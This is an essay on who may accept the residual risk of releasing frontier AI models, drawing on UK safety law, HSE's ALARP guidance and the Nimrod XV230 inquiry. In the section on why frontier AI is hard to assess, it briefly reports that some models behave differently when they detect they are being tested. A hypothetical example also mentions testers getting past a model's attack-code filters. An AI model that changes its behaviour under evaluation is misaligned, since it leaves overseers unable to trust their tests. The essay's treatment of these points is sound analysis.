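# Who should be allowed to sign off the residual risk of deploying frontier AI

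## What it means to sign off residual risk

Precautions rarely remove all the risk from a dangerous activity. A chemical plant with sound valves and well-trained staff can still leak, so someone with authority has to decide whether it may run anyway. Safety engineers call the remaining risk residual risk. A sign-off, or more formally a risk acceptance, is the recorded decision to go ahead despite that risk. Some safety regimes, including those of British defence and the US government, specify who may make this decision. Companies that build the most capable AI models face the same kind of decision whenever they release a new one, and the chief executive or a delegate usually makes it. It is unsettled whether that is the right person and who else could do it.

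### Hazard, risk and what remains

The basic terms come from engineering standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide to drafting such standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A bottle of acid is always a hazard, but its risk depends on how badly the acid burns, who comes near it, how likely the bottle is to break, and whether anyone could get out of the way in time.

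Residual risk, in the same guide, is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it are in place. ISO/IEC hold that every product carries some, so they advise writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", for example, because buyers may take "safety" as a promise that nothing can happen to them. An older ISO vocabulary, quoted in BCM Institute's *Residual Risk*, adds that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". Whoever signs off the residual risk therefore accepts the dangers on the list and any that nobody found.

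The Serbian national standards institute (ISS) glossary entry *risk acceptance* defines the term as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". A company that ships a product without anyone having thought about the danger has taken a risk, but nobody there has accepted it in this sense. Nor can a person accept risk in general, only a particular risk that somebody has described. According to a note in the entry, accepted risks stay under monitoring and review, so that work continues after sign-off.

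Accepting a risk is a decision, but it is easy to confuse with a level of risk. ISO/IEC define "tolerable risk" as the level of risk that is acceptable in a given context by the current values of society, and they treat "acceptable risk" as a synonym. Somebody still has to judge that a particular plant or model falls within that level, and the definition does not specify who should make that judgment.

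### Four roles in one decision

The closest term for whoever signs off residual risk is "risk owner", which ISO's *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a vocabulary standard, defines as the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". But accountability and authority often sit with different people, so it helps to separate four roles: an adviser who assesses the risk, a signatory who accepts it, an overseer who can reverse the acceptance, and a duty holder who is legally answerable for it.

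Suppose a company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and wants to sell access to it. The company's safety team tests the model, adds filters to block requests for attack code, and tests again. Skilled testers still sometimes get past the filters. The team records this, estimates what a criminal could do with the model's answers, and recommends launching to vetted customers only. So far the team has only advised the company, which is free to reject the recommendation.

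The head of product reads the report, asks for another week of tests, and then signs a memo stating that the launch will go ahead, which customers will get access, and what monitoring will be in place. This makes the head of product the signatory. A safety team that had no power to refuse a release did not approve it, though people often say it did. Someone else approved the release, perhaps without a record.

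The memo then goes to a committee of the board, which can delay, narrow or cancel the launch, before or after launch day. This power to reverse the decision makes the committee an overseer. If it could only comment, it would be a second adviser, whatever its title. A regulator could also be an overseer if the law gave it the same power.

Some months later a gang uses the model to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital's lawyers want to know who had a legal duty to control the risk. If the law puts this duty on the company, the company is the duty holder and pays any damages or fines, while the head of product, who signed off the risk, may have moved to another firm. A different law could put the duty on the head of product personally, so that the signatory is also the duty holder and can be held liable.

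American aviation separates these roles in practice. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines and manufacturers but also runs air traffic control, so it has to keep two roles apart inside one agency. Under the FAA's *Safety Risk Management Policy* (2023), the purpose of risk assessment is to inform decision makers, which is the adviser's work. The companies that provide aviation products and services own and control their operations, assess their own risks and can stop operating if they must. As regulator, the FAA can impose rules, withhold approvals and check a company's assessment with an independent one, but this does not make it the owner of the operation. Statute, cost-benefit requirements or the state of technology may prevent the regulator from reducing a risk to an acceptable level. Under the policy, its staff must then document the decision and their reasons,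 and keep monitoring the risk. When the FAA directs air traffic, it is in the same position as the companies and must also apply the precautions itself.

### Frontier AI and the ways to deploy it

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, whereas older systems did one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is therefore probably not there now, even though it is as capable as it was then.

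The core of a frontier AI model is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Deployment means putting a model to use, and the forms of deployment differ mainly in who gets the weights.

A developer can first deploy a model to its own staff, for instance to write code or run experiments. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the most advanced systems are often used inside the company before anyone outside sees them, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this step than about public releases. The developer can then offer the model through paid and public services, either in an application such as a chatbot or through a programming interface that lets customers' own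 software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for their own purposes. In all of these arrangements the developer keeps control of the weights, so it can watch for abuse, close an account, repair a filter for every user at once, or switch the service off.

The developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. This lets researchers study the model closely, people with little money adapt it to a neglected language, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But nobody can recall the weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which will stop many casual users, but a determined one will find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A person with the weights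 can also remove the safeguards with further training.

In the example of the software-flaw model, the board committee's power to reverse its decision depends on how the company releases the model. If the model runs as a service, the committee can change its mind in the third week and shut it down, though it cannot undo a break-in that has already happened. If the company has published the weights, the committee can keep reviewing the accepted risk, as the standard definition calls for, but it cannot recall the model once anyone has downloaded it.

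### Safety frameworks and safety cases

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they assess severe risks and decide whether to deploy a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. One threshold that METR quotes from Anthropic's policy of the time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine policies also set conditions under which the company would halt a deployment. A few policies name who decides. Under NVIDIA's policy, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a model at the fourth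 of five risk levels needs approval from the head of the business unit, and one at the fifth level needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee.

A safety case is a document in which a company argues, with evidence for each step, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. It covers one system in one setting, whereas the framework is a standing policy. Other industries have used safety cases for decades, and a few AI developers now write them for particular risks. Of the four roles, preparing a safety case falls to the adviser, and the signatory accepts or rejects it. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that the method will carry over easily to AI. Engineers designed it for mature technical systems, it cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of, and a polished argument may make readers more confident than they should be.

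### Three questions for any sign-off

Anyone setting up an arrangement for accepting risk has to answer the same three questions, whether at a coal mine, a bank or an AI company.

1. How far must the risk be reduced first?
2. Who may accept what is left?
3. Who answers if it goes wrong?

Practice varies a great deal in how the acceptable level of risk is set. In American aviation, the FAA, not the individual company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, according to Ziosi and colleagues. British safety law mostly sets no number and instead requires every "reasonably practicable" precaution, meaning every one whose cost does not far outweigh the risk it removes. AI developers have mostly done neither. They rely on capability thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues find often leave out the safety margin needed to allow for errors in testing or safeguards that fail. Developers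 also tend to judge each risk separately, and their published policies seldom explain how to add the risks up. A model's biological risk and cyber risk may each be acceptable when the two combined are not. Some companies ask only how much a new model adds to the risk from existing models, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large one over time.

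The second question is about authority, which covers the signatory's rank, how much risk someone of that rank may accept, and who can overrule the decision. So far, frontier AI companies have mostly answered this question themselves. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that there was no established way to validate a developer's acceptance of risk before release.

Someone who answers for a decision can lose their job, have to pay damages or go to prison, but a regime can specify who signs while leaving these consequences vague. They are considerably vague for AI, where responsibility for a given harm may be spread across the developer of the model, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed the application and the person who used it. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with this.

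### What makes frontier AI a hard case

Two features of frontier AI matter for all three questions. First, much of the harm would fall on third parties, who face the risk but neither run the activity nor agreed to it. The hospital in the example never bought the model. Bengio and colleagues give the case of someone generating sexual images of a real person without consent, where the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim.

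Nobody can measure the risk well. Developers test their models before release, but a test score does not reliably predict what a model will do in the world, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. For some dangers, such as a loss of human control over AI systems, Ziosi and colleagues point to a lack of relevant historical data for estimating a probability. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give a robust figure for how reliably an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

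## The coal mine cases and the test of gross disproportion

The first of the three questions is how far a risk must come down before anyone may accept it. British safety law answers that it must come down as far as is "reasonably practicable". Parliament put that phrase into the mining laws and never defined it, so judges had to work out what it meant when injured miners and the widows of miners came to court.

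### Edwards v National Coal Board

Joseph Edwards was a timberman at Marine Colliery in south Wales, where he put up wooden supports underground. He was walking along a travelling road, a tunnel miners used to reach their work, when a large part of the side wall fell and killed him. The wall had looked sound, but there was a "glassy slant" behind it, a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the rock beside it. This one was a fossilised tree. Edwards's widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident.

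The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could avoid liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable. The widow therefore did not need to show that the Board had been careless. The trial judge cleared it of negligence, because no inspection could have found the slant.

The Board's lawyers argued that this road was no different from any other. If the law required supports here, they said, it required them in every road of every mine, including the safe ones, and no owner could afford that. The trial judge agreed and called supporting every road a stupendous undertaking. The widow's lawyers argued that the court should not hear evidence about cost at all. They said the excuse covered unforeseen accidents and interference by outsiders, not an owner's decision to save money.

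In 1949 the Court of Appeal rejected both positions. All three judges accepted that cost could count, but they found against the Board because it had proved nothing about cost. It gave no figures for the mines as a whole or for this road, which was only about 400 yards long and already had supports along roughly half its length. Lord Justice Tucker said it might have helped the Board to show that it had inherited mines in mixed condition, had a plan for securing the most urgent areas first, and could not have reached this road by the day of the accident. But it had no such plan to show. Nobody at the Board had accepted the risk it took, because its officials had never considered whether to support this road, although more than half the existing roads already had supports, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a summary of the case.

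Lord Justice Asquith supplied the formula that lawyers still quote. The owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner may leave the precaution out only if the two are in "gross disproportion", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Asquith added that the owner has to do this weighing before the accident, so a court cannot hold against the owner a danger that only the accident revealed. But an owner who never did the weighing has to reconstruct it in front of a judge after someone has died.

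The judges disagreed on what to weigh. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died. Tucker looked mainly at that road but would also have considered everything else the owner had to do. Asquith thought the Board's evidence fell short whichever approach the court took. The choice matters a great deal for rare, hidden flaws, because guarding against them looks cheap in the one road where a wall fell but ruinously expensive across a whole coalfield.

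Asquith took the idea of weighing from Lord Atkin's judgment in Coltness Iron v Sharp (1938), but added the word "gross" himself. In that case an engineer had removed the guard from a machine in a mine to repair and test it, and a worker who came over to look put his hand in the moving parts. Lord Atkin thought the owners had a defence. The machine was exposed for only a few minutes, in a spot where hardly anyone but the engineer was likely to be, and the time, trouble and expense of any other protection were "so disproportionate" that the law did not require it. The trial judge had thought a couple of trestles or planks would have been enough.

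### Marshall v Gotham

Five years after Edwards, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a very similar case the other way. Marl, a soft clayey rock, had fallen from the roof of a gypsum mine and killed a workman. ICLR's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952), the law report of the earlier appeal, attributes the fall to slickenside, a polished surface within the rock along which a block can slip without warning. The company tested its roofs by tapping them and did not prop them. Its duty was to make the roof secure so far as was reasonably practicable.

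In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Jenkins had considered what he called an extreme form of the claimant's argument, that an owner had to install any support that engineering allowed unless it made the mine physically or economically impossible to work. He replied that an owner would then have to prop a roof even if the best mining engineers in the country had told the owner it was perfectly secure, and would be liable if it fell through some cause that nobody could have foreseen. Jenkins thought it could not be reasonable to do more than appeared necessary on the best assessment available just before the accident.

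The company also won in the House of Lords. Lord Reid reasoned that the danger was very rare and that props would have been a considerable but not prohibitive expense. They would also not have given anything like complete protection, he said, and might have made the miners feel safer than they were. The rock had behaved in much the same way in both mines, but the results differed largely because Gotham could give evidence of a system for checking its roofs and reasons for going no further, and the Coal Board could do neither.

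### The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974

Mines and factories had their own safety statutes. In 1974 Parliament added general duties for employers of almost every kind. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act requires an employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work. Section 3 requires it to run its business so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, people it does not employ, such as neighbours, visitors and passers-by, are not exposed to risks to their health or safety.

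A breach of either duty is a crime. The older cases were claims for compensation, and the general duties in the 1974 Act do not give an injured person a right to sue. But the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains that the pre-1974 judgments still influence how lawyers understand the phrase. These compensation judgments, including one about a widow's damages, therefore help determine whether a company has committed an offence.

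An organisation can commit an offence under section 3 without harming anyone. The trustees of the Science Museum in London faced prosecution in the early 1990s after inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in cooling towers on one of their buildings. Nobody had fallen ill, and the trustees argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. The Court of Appeal held in 1993 that "risk" in section 3 means a possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not have to show that the bacteria had reached anybody. The section also applies to small organisations. In April 2025, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, reported a £20,000 fine under section 3 for a school trust that had made no attempt to stop dangerous tree felling, even after an incident the day before.

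In Austin Rover (1990), the House of Lords held that what was reasonably practicable depended on the foreseeable risk of injury as well as the cost of preventing it. A contractor's employee had died in a flash fire while cleaning a paint booth at a car factory, after the contractor's men broke the agreed safety rules. The judges cleared the car maker, which had been prosecuted under a neighbouring section of the Act that covers whoever controls the premises. According to *Health and Safety at Work Act*, a note by the law firm CMS, the Court of Appeal later preferred Lord Goff's approach in Austin Rover to a line of cases that had left foreseeability out of the test.

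Under section 40 of the Act, once the prosecution has proved that the duty applied and that people were at risk, the defendant must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The leading case on this is R v Chargot, which the House of Lords decided in December 2008. Shaun Riley had died in January 2003 while driving a dumper truck during construction work on a farm, and nobody established the precise cause. He was not wearing a seat belt, and according to CMS's *R v Chargot* nobody had provided training or safety helmets or carried out a risk assessment. A jury convicted his employer under section 2 and the main contractor under section 3.

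The companies appealed, arguing that the prosecution should have had to say exactly what they had done wrong. The Lords disagreed. As CaseMine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v* summarises the ruling, sections 2 and 3 require employers to achieve a result, people's safety. If the prosecution proves that the work created a material risk, that is enough to show that the employer has not achieved this result, and the employer must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable. The defendants also argued that this reversal of the burden of proof violated the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Lords held that it was proportionate, partly because employers choose to engage in a regulated activity.

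The risk must still be real. Lord Hope noted in Chargot that the Act does not aim to impose wholly unreasonable burdens, and that it deals with material risks which any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. Prosecutors worried that they would now have to prove what a reasonable person would have appreciated, but the Court of Appeal soon ruled otherwise in R v EGS (2009). According to Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine*, Lord Justice Dyson held that the prosecution must prove only that the risk was not fanciful or trivial, not that anyone could have foreseen it. In 2011 the same court partly retreated from this position and treated foreseeability as relevant to whether a risk exists at all.

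An individual can also commit an offence. Section 37 applies when a company has broken the law with the consent or connivance of one of its officers, or because of that officer's neglect. The third defendant in Chargot was a director of both companies. He said he had been directly involved in running the work, and the Lords held that the jury could infer at least neglect from this. He had to pay a £75,000 fine and £100,000 in costs. Since 2009, courts have also been able to imprison an officer in his position for up to two years.

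The European Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice (case C-127/05), arguing that "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave employers an excuse that a 1989 European directive did not allow. The directive required employers to ensure the safety of their workers, with exceptions only for unusual and unforeseeable events. The court dismissed the claim in 2007. In Chargot the Lords cited the ruling to show that the directive does not require absolute liability, meaning liability for every injury however careful the employer has been.

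### Whether "gross" belongs in the test

No judgment has settled how far the burden of a precaution must outweigh the risk before an employer may leave it out. The fullest argument about this was in Baker v Quantum Clothing, a case about the knitting factories of Nottinghamshire and Derbyshire. From 1971 to 1989 Mrs Baker worked in noise of between 85 and 90 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, and it damaged her hearing. A government code of practice from 1972 recommended a limit of 90 decibels. The Factories Act 1961 required her employer to keep the workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable, and the courts had to decide whether the employer could rely on the code.

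In the Court of Appeal in 2009, Lady Justice Smith held that a cost somewhat out of proportion to the risk does not excuse an employer, because the disproportion must be gross. She also held that the "quantum of risk" covers the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood. According to *Baker v. Quantum* (2009), a note from Old Square Chambers, one of whose barristers led the workers' legal team, the court found that ear protection was neither difficult nor expensive to provide and that long exposure to the noise would damage the hearing of a substantial number of workers. It concluded that employers should have provided protection from January 1978.

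Two years later the Supreme Court reversed this by three votes to two. According to the official press summary, *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (UK Supreme Court, 2011), the majority held that "safe" is relative and that courts must judge it by the knowledge and standards of the time. The code was official and clear, so an average employer could rely on it until the late 1980s and was not liable before 1990. Two companies that understood the danger better were potentially liable from 1985. The dissenting judges thought that the code and other material available by 1976 should have alerted employers to the risk, and that ear protection would have reduced it at no great cost. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, thought the ruling effectively ended claims for exposure at these levels between 1978 and 1990.

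Lord Mance, who gave the lead judgment, also objected to the word "gross". He called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", because the Act required the employer only to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. Elliott and Appleby, a barrister and a solicitor who write on safety law, expanded on his objection. They point out that Edwards was a compensation claim that predated the 1974 Act, and that Asquith never applied his own test because the Board had given him no evidence to weigh. In Marshall, Lord Oaksey asked only whether the precautions were "disproportionate", and Lord Reid held that an employer must take a practicable precaution "unless in all the circumstances that would be unreasonable". Although two of the five judges in Marshall referred to Asquith's judgment, none spoke of gross disproportion.

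These points weaken the authority of the word but do not replace it with anything. Lord Mance's remark seems to have had little effect on the result in Baker, where the employers won because they had followed the standards of their day. When the Court of Appeal had the chance to clarify the test in R v Tangerine Confectionery (2011), it only listed relevant circumstances, chiefly how foreseeable and grave the injury was and what the proposed precautions would involve. Elliott and Appleby also suggest that Asquith set the bar high because he was reluctant to soften a duty that Parliament had made unconditional. This explanation does not fit the Coal Mines Act very well, since the Act had an express "reasonably practicable" excuse.

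Their other main argument is that a crime should require a worse lapse than a civil wrong. They propose dividing the cost of a precaution by the number of deaths it can be expected to prevent, and comparing the result with £1.5 million, the value that the Department for Transport then placed on preventing one death. An employer that left out a precaution costing less than this per death prevented would have to pay compensation, but it would commit a crime only if the precaution cost less than about £0.5 million per death prevented. They reach the lower figure by reasoning that a prosecutor must prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt. But under section 40 the defendant has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a precaution was not reasonably practicable, so the high criminal standard of proof gives little support to the lower figure.

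HSE keeps "gross" in its guidance to inspectors, so an employer can rule out a precaution only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE treats this as a deliberate bias towards safety, which should grow with the risk and which partly makes up for imprecise estimates of costs and benefits. It concedes that no authoritative case has decided whether the margin should grow with the risk. Removing "gross" might change less than either side supposes. Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, found that even in ordinary negligence cases, English judges who balance costs against benefits often require a precaution unless its cost is disproportionately greater than its benefit, so a smaller margin in favour of safety would probably survive.

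### What goes on the scales

British engineers and regulators usually call the result of this weighing ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk is ALARP when any further precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE applies the same tests to this phrase as to "so far as is reasonably practicable".

The sacrifice includes the cost of installing, running and maintaining the precaution, and any production lost because of it. Savings from the precaution come off the total. Whether the business can afford it is irrelevant. The Court of Appeal took the same view in R v Howe (1999), reasoning that employees of a small company would otherwise face more danger than those of a large one. Elliott and Appleby would make an exception for public bodies, because Parliament fixes their budgets.

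HSE's guidance also requires an employer to assess the risk of the whole system rather than of one hazard, one place or one period. The employer must then check individual locations, because a precaution that would cost too much to apply everywhere may still be reasonably practicable where the danger is greatest. This is a sensible answer to the disagreement in Edwards about whether to consider one road or all of them. If several precautions pass the test, the employer must take the option, or combination of options, that leaves the lowest residual risk, even if another is much cheaper.

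In practice, few employers calculate the costs and risks. For everyday hazards, inspectors compare what a business does with established good practice, assuming that whoever established the practice has already weighed the costs and risks. HSE warns that a habit shared by a whole industry is not necessarily good practice. Where no relevant good practice exists, the employer has to weigh the costs and risks itself.

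HSE's policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets tolerability limits, above which an activity may not normally go ahead, whatever it would cost to reduce the risk. For workers, the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, it is 1 in 10,000. Below about 1 in a million per year, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually press for further reductions. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP. The figures are guidance for HSE's own judgment and do not appear in any statute.

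The same document has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. An accident that would kill 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. A limit on individual risk would miss some of these accidents. Suppose 20,000 people live near a chemical plant, and an explosion that would kill 50 of them has a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening in any year. The average resident's yearly chance of dying in it is 1 in 1.6 million, which is within the broadly acceptable range, yet the plant fails the criterion for large accidents. HSE treats such accidents differently because it considers society more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

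HSE has no formula for how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. The best-known figures come from its evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. For risks to workers, it suggested that an operator should have to take a precaution costing up to three times its benefit. For risks to the public, the factor rose from two for low risks to ten for high ones. These multipliers, called disproportion factors, are a regulator's suggestions for one industry, and a court could choose others.

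### A roof support in figures

Suppose a mine owner is considering a roof support that costs £50,000 and will last 20 years. It would cut the annual chance that a rock fall kills someone from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The owner values preventing a death at £2 million, a figure chosen only for illustration.

- The support lowers the yearly chance of a death by 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009.
- Over 20 years it prevents 0.0009 × 20 = 0.018 deaths on average.
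- The expected harm it prevents is worth 0.018 × £2 million = £36,000.
- The cost is £50,000 ÷ £36,000, or about 1.4 times the benefit.

Under the gross disproportion test, the owner must build the support, because its cost is only 1.4 times its benefit, well short of gross disproportion. With the Sizewell factor of three for workers, the owner would have to pay up to £108,000 for it. The word "gross" may well decide the case. If the law required only precautions that pay for themselves, the owner could leave the support out, because it costs about £2.8 million for each death it prevents. If the test were simple disproportion, lawyers could argue either way.

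Suppose a cheaper support, at £20,000, would only halve the risk. It would prevent £20,000 of expected harm, equal to its cost, and an accountant would prefer it. The owner must still buy the more expensive one, because it leaves less risk and its cost is not grossly disproportionate.

The Coal Board's argument in Edwards can be put in the same terms. Suppose the owner has 100 roads, and only one hides the flaw, but the owner cannot tell which. Supporting them all costs £5 million and still prevents only £36,000 of expected harm. The cost is now about 139 times the benefit, so the owner may leave the supports out, at least if the court treats all the roads as one unit. A cheap way of finding the bad road would change the answer, because the owner could then support that road alone. The duty therefore depends on what the owner knows and can find out, as well as on how dangerous the rock is.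 Frontier AI developers have particular trouble with this part of the test because they can seldom put a figure on their risks.

Even the better support leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death every year, which amounts to £4,000 of expected harm over 20 years. At a factor of three, the owner would not have to spend more than £12,000 to remove this risk. If no precaution is available within that limit, the risk is ALARP. Someone at the mine can then sign off the residual risk, which the law allows the business to run even though a miner may still die from it.

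### What a signature does in law

If the mine manager signs a statement that the risk is ALARP without buying the support, the signature does not make the risk lawful. The 1974 Act gives nobody the power to accept a risk that does not meet the standard. The company has either done all that was reasonably practicable or committed an offence, and HSE acknowledges that only the courts can finally decide which. Before a court rules, inspectors can stop work they consider unsafe, and HSE can reject a safety case in industries where operators must submit one before they start. HSE therefore oversees the manager's decision, but reviewing it does not make HSE the duty holder.

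A court may judge a decision long after it was made. Matthew Gunn, who had epilepsy, died in 2014 after a fall on the stairs of the Morrisons supermarket in Tewkesbury where he worked. Barry Smith reports in *Health & Safety Update* that a jury convicted the company in February 2023 of breaching its duty under section 2 and of failing to carry out and review a risk assessment. The judge fined it £3.5 million. In Baker, the courts were still deciding in 2011 what employers should have done about noise in the 1970s.

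The duty also stays with the organisation, whoever signs. According to Local Government Lawyer, the courts have long recognised that the duties under sections 2 and 3 are non-delegable, meaning an employer cannot escape them by handing them to someone else. A company can let a manager or an outside consultant make the decision, but it will still be the defendant if the decision was wrong.

A signed acceptance can still matter as evidence. A record of the risk, the precautions considered and the reasons for rejecting some of them is the kind of proof that the Coal Board lacked, and it can help a company discharge its burden under section 40. The same document could harm the person who signed it. If a court finds that the company should have done more, the signature may show that a director knew of the danger and agreed to go ahead, which comes close to the "consent" that section 37 requires.

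Many signatories would fall outside section 37. It covers directors, managers, company secretaries and similar officers, and the courts have read "manager" narrowly, to mean someone with real power over the company's policy. A head of product who signs for a release might or might not qualify. Lower-ranking employees have a duty under section 7 of the Act to take reasonable care for themselves and others their work may affect. If one of them takes reasonable care but still makes the wrong decision in signing, only the company commits an offence.

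## The loss of Nimrod XV230 and named duty holders in British defence

At a mine, the company keeps the legal duty no matter who signs. The British armed forces also make a named officer personally responsible for the risk, usually one who commands the people exposed to it. They adopted this arrangement after a fire destroyed Nimrod XV230, a patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan. An inquiry found that two companies and the Ministry of Defence had all approved the aircraft's safety case without any of them properly examining the danger that killed the crew.

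### The fire over Afghanistan

The Nimrod MR2 was a maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) also used for surveillance over land. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air and turned towards its patrol area with 14 people on board. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* (2016), the crew reported warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, sent a mayday and began descending towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded on the way, killing everyone on board.

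Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the inquiry's summary, records that most of the wreckage later disappeared, though investigators had photographs and had recovered crucial recording equipment.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling, run back along the fuselage and caught fire on a very hot air pipe. The danger had built up over two decades, as engineers fitted the pipe in about 1969, added a cooling system that drew on the same hot air in about 1979, and made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. The bay where the fire probably started had no fire detector or extinguisher, so the crew could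 not have saved the aircraft.

### The safety case and the people who signed it

The ministry had commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod a few years before the accident. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*). He thought a competent safety case would have caught the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

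When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it told the ministry that the aircraft was acceptably safe to operate. It had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not told its customer how much work remained. The list of hazards included the danger of fuel meeting hot air in the part of the aircraft where XV230 probably caught fire. The project team later rated such a fire improbable. In November 2004, while the team was still working through the list, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have made everyone look again.

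The head of the project team held formal authority over the aircraft's airworthiness, but a much more junior manager handled the safety case with little supervision. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported the work of BAE, the manufacturer, without having read BAE's reports. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The ministry could also take comfort from QinetiQ's support, QinetiQ from BAE's assurance, and BAE from the ministry's willingness to accept its work.

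Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name, five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. According to *Nimrod Review*, an article in the aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, he wrote that he named people only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest". But he also found that the ministry had spread ownership of risk across so many posts that its staff lacked clear guidance on who could accept how much. Years of reorganisation and budget cuts had drawn senior attention away from airworthiness. The officers who sent Nimrods on missions were too little involved in the safety case, although they knew best how crews used the aircraft.

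### Senior, operating and delivery duty holders

UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) summarises the government's response, which included a new military aviation authority and changes to how airworthiness was managed. The Military Aviation Authority opened in 2010. Since 2015 it has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, a regulator inside the ministry that also covers areas such as ships, land vehicles and explosives.

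The Military Aviation Authority's rule on roles and responsibilities, *RA 1020*, sets out three levels of duty holder. The senior duty holder is normally the head of a service, such as the Chief of the Air Staff. Below them, an operating duty holder commands a large part of the service, such as a group of air stations, and owns the safety case for each type of aircraft. A delivery duty holder, often a station commander, runs day-to-day flying. The senior and delivery duty holders own the parts of the safety case that they contribute.

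The chain of command appoints duty holders in writing. The ministry's top civil servant appoints the senior duty holder on behalf of the Secretary of State. The senior duty holder appoints the operating duty holders, who appoint the delivery duty holders. Each letter names one person and the activities they are accountable for, and a successor takes over the risks along with the post. Duty holders also have their own experts. A Military Aviation Authority notice of proposed changes to RA 1020 lists a senior operator, a chief air engineer and managers for maintenance and continuing airworthiness among the required appointments. On the Nimrod, by contrast, a project team outside the flying command was responsible for the engineering judgment.

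Every risk to life must be "ALARP and tolerable", in the regime's standard phrase, and the duty holder must meet both conditions before signing. A 1 in 200 chance of death each year would exceed HSE's limit for workers even if no engineer could think of a way to reduce the risk further.

A delivery duty holder who cannot meet both conditions with the money, staff and authority available must refer the risk upwards. The more severe and likely the harm, the more senior the officer who must own the risk, as in the American military. The final referral is from the senior duty holder to the Secretary of State. Meanwhile, a duty holder at any level can restrict or stop the activity, and must do so if the risk is not both ALARP and tolerable and nobody more senior has agreed to carry it. The Defence Safety Authority, which oversees duty holders from outside the chain of command, can also order a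 stop.

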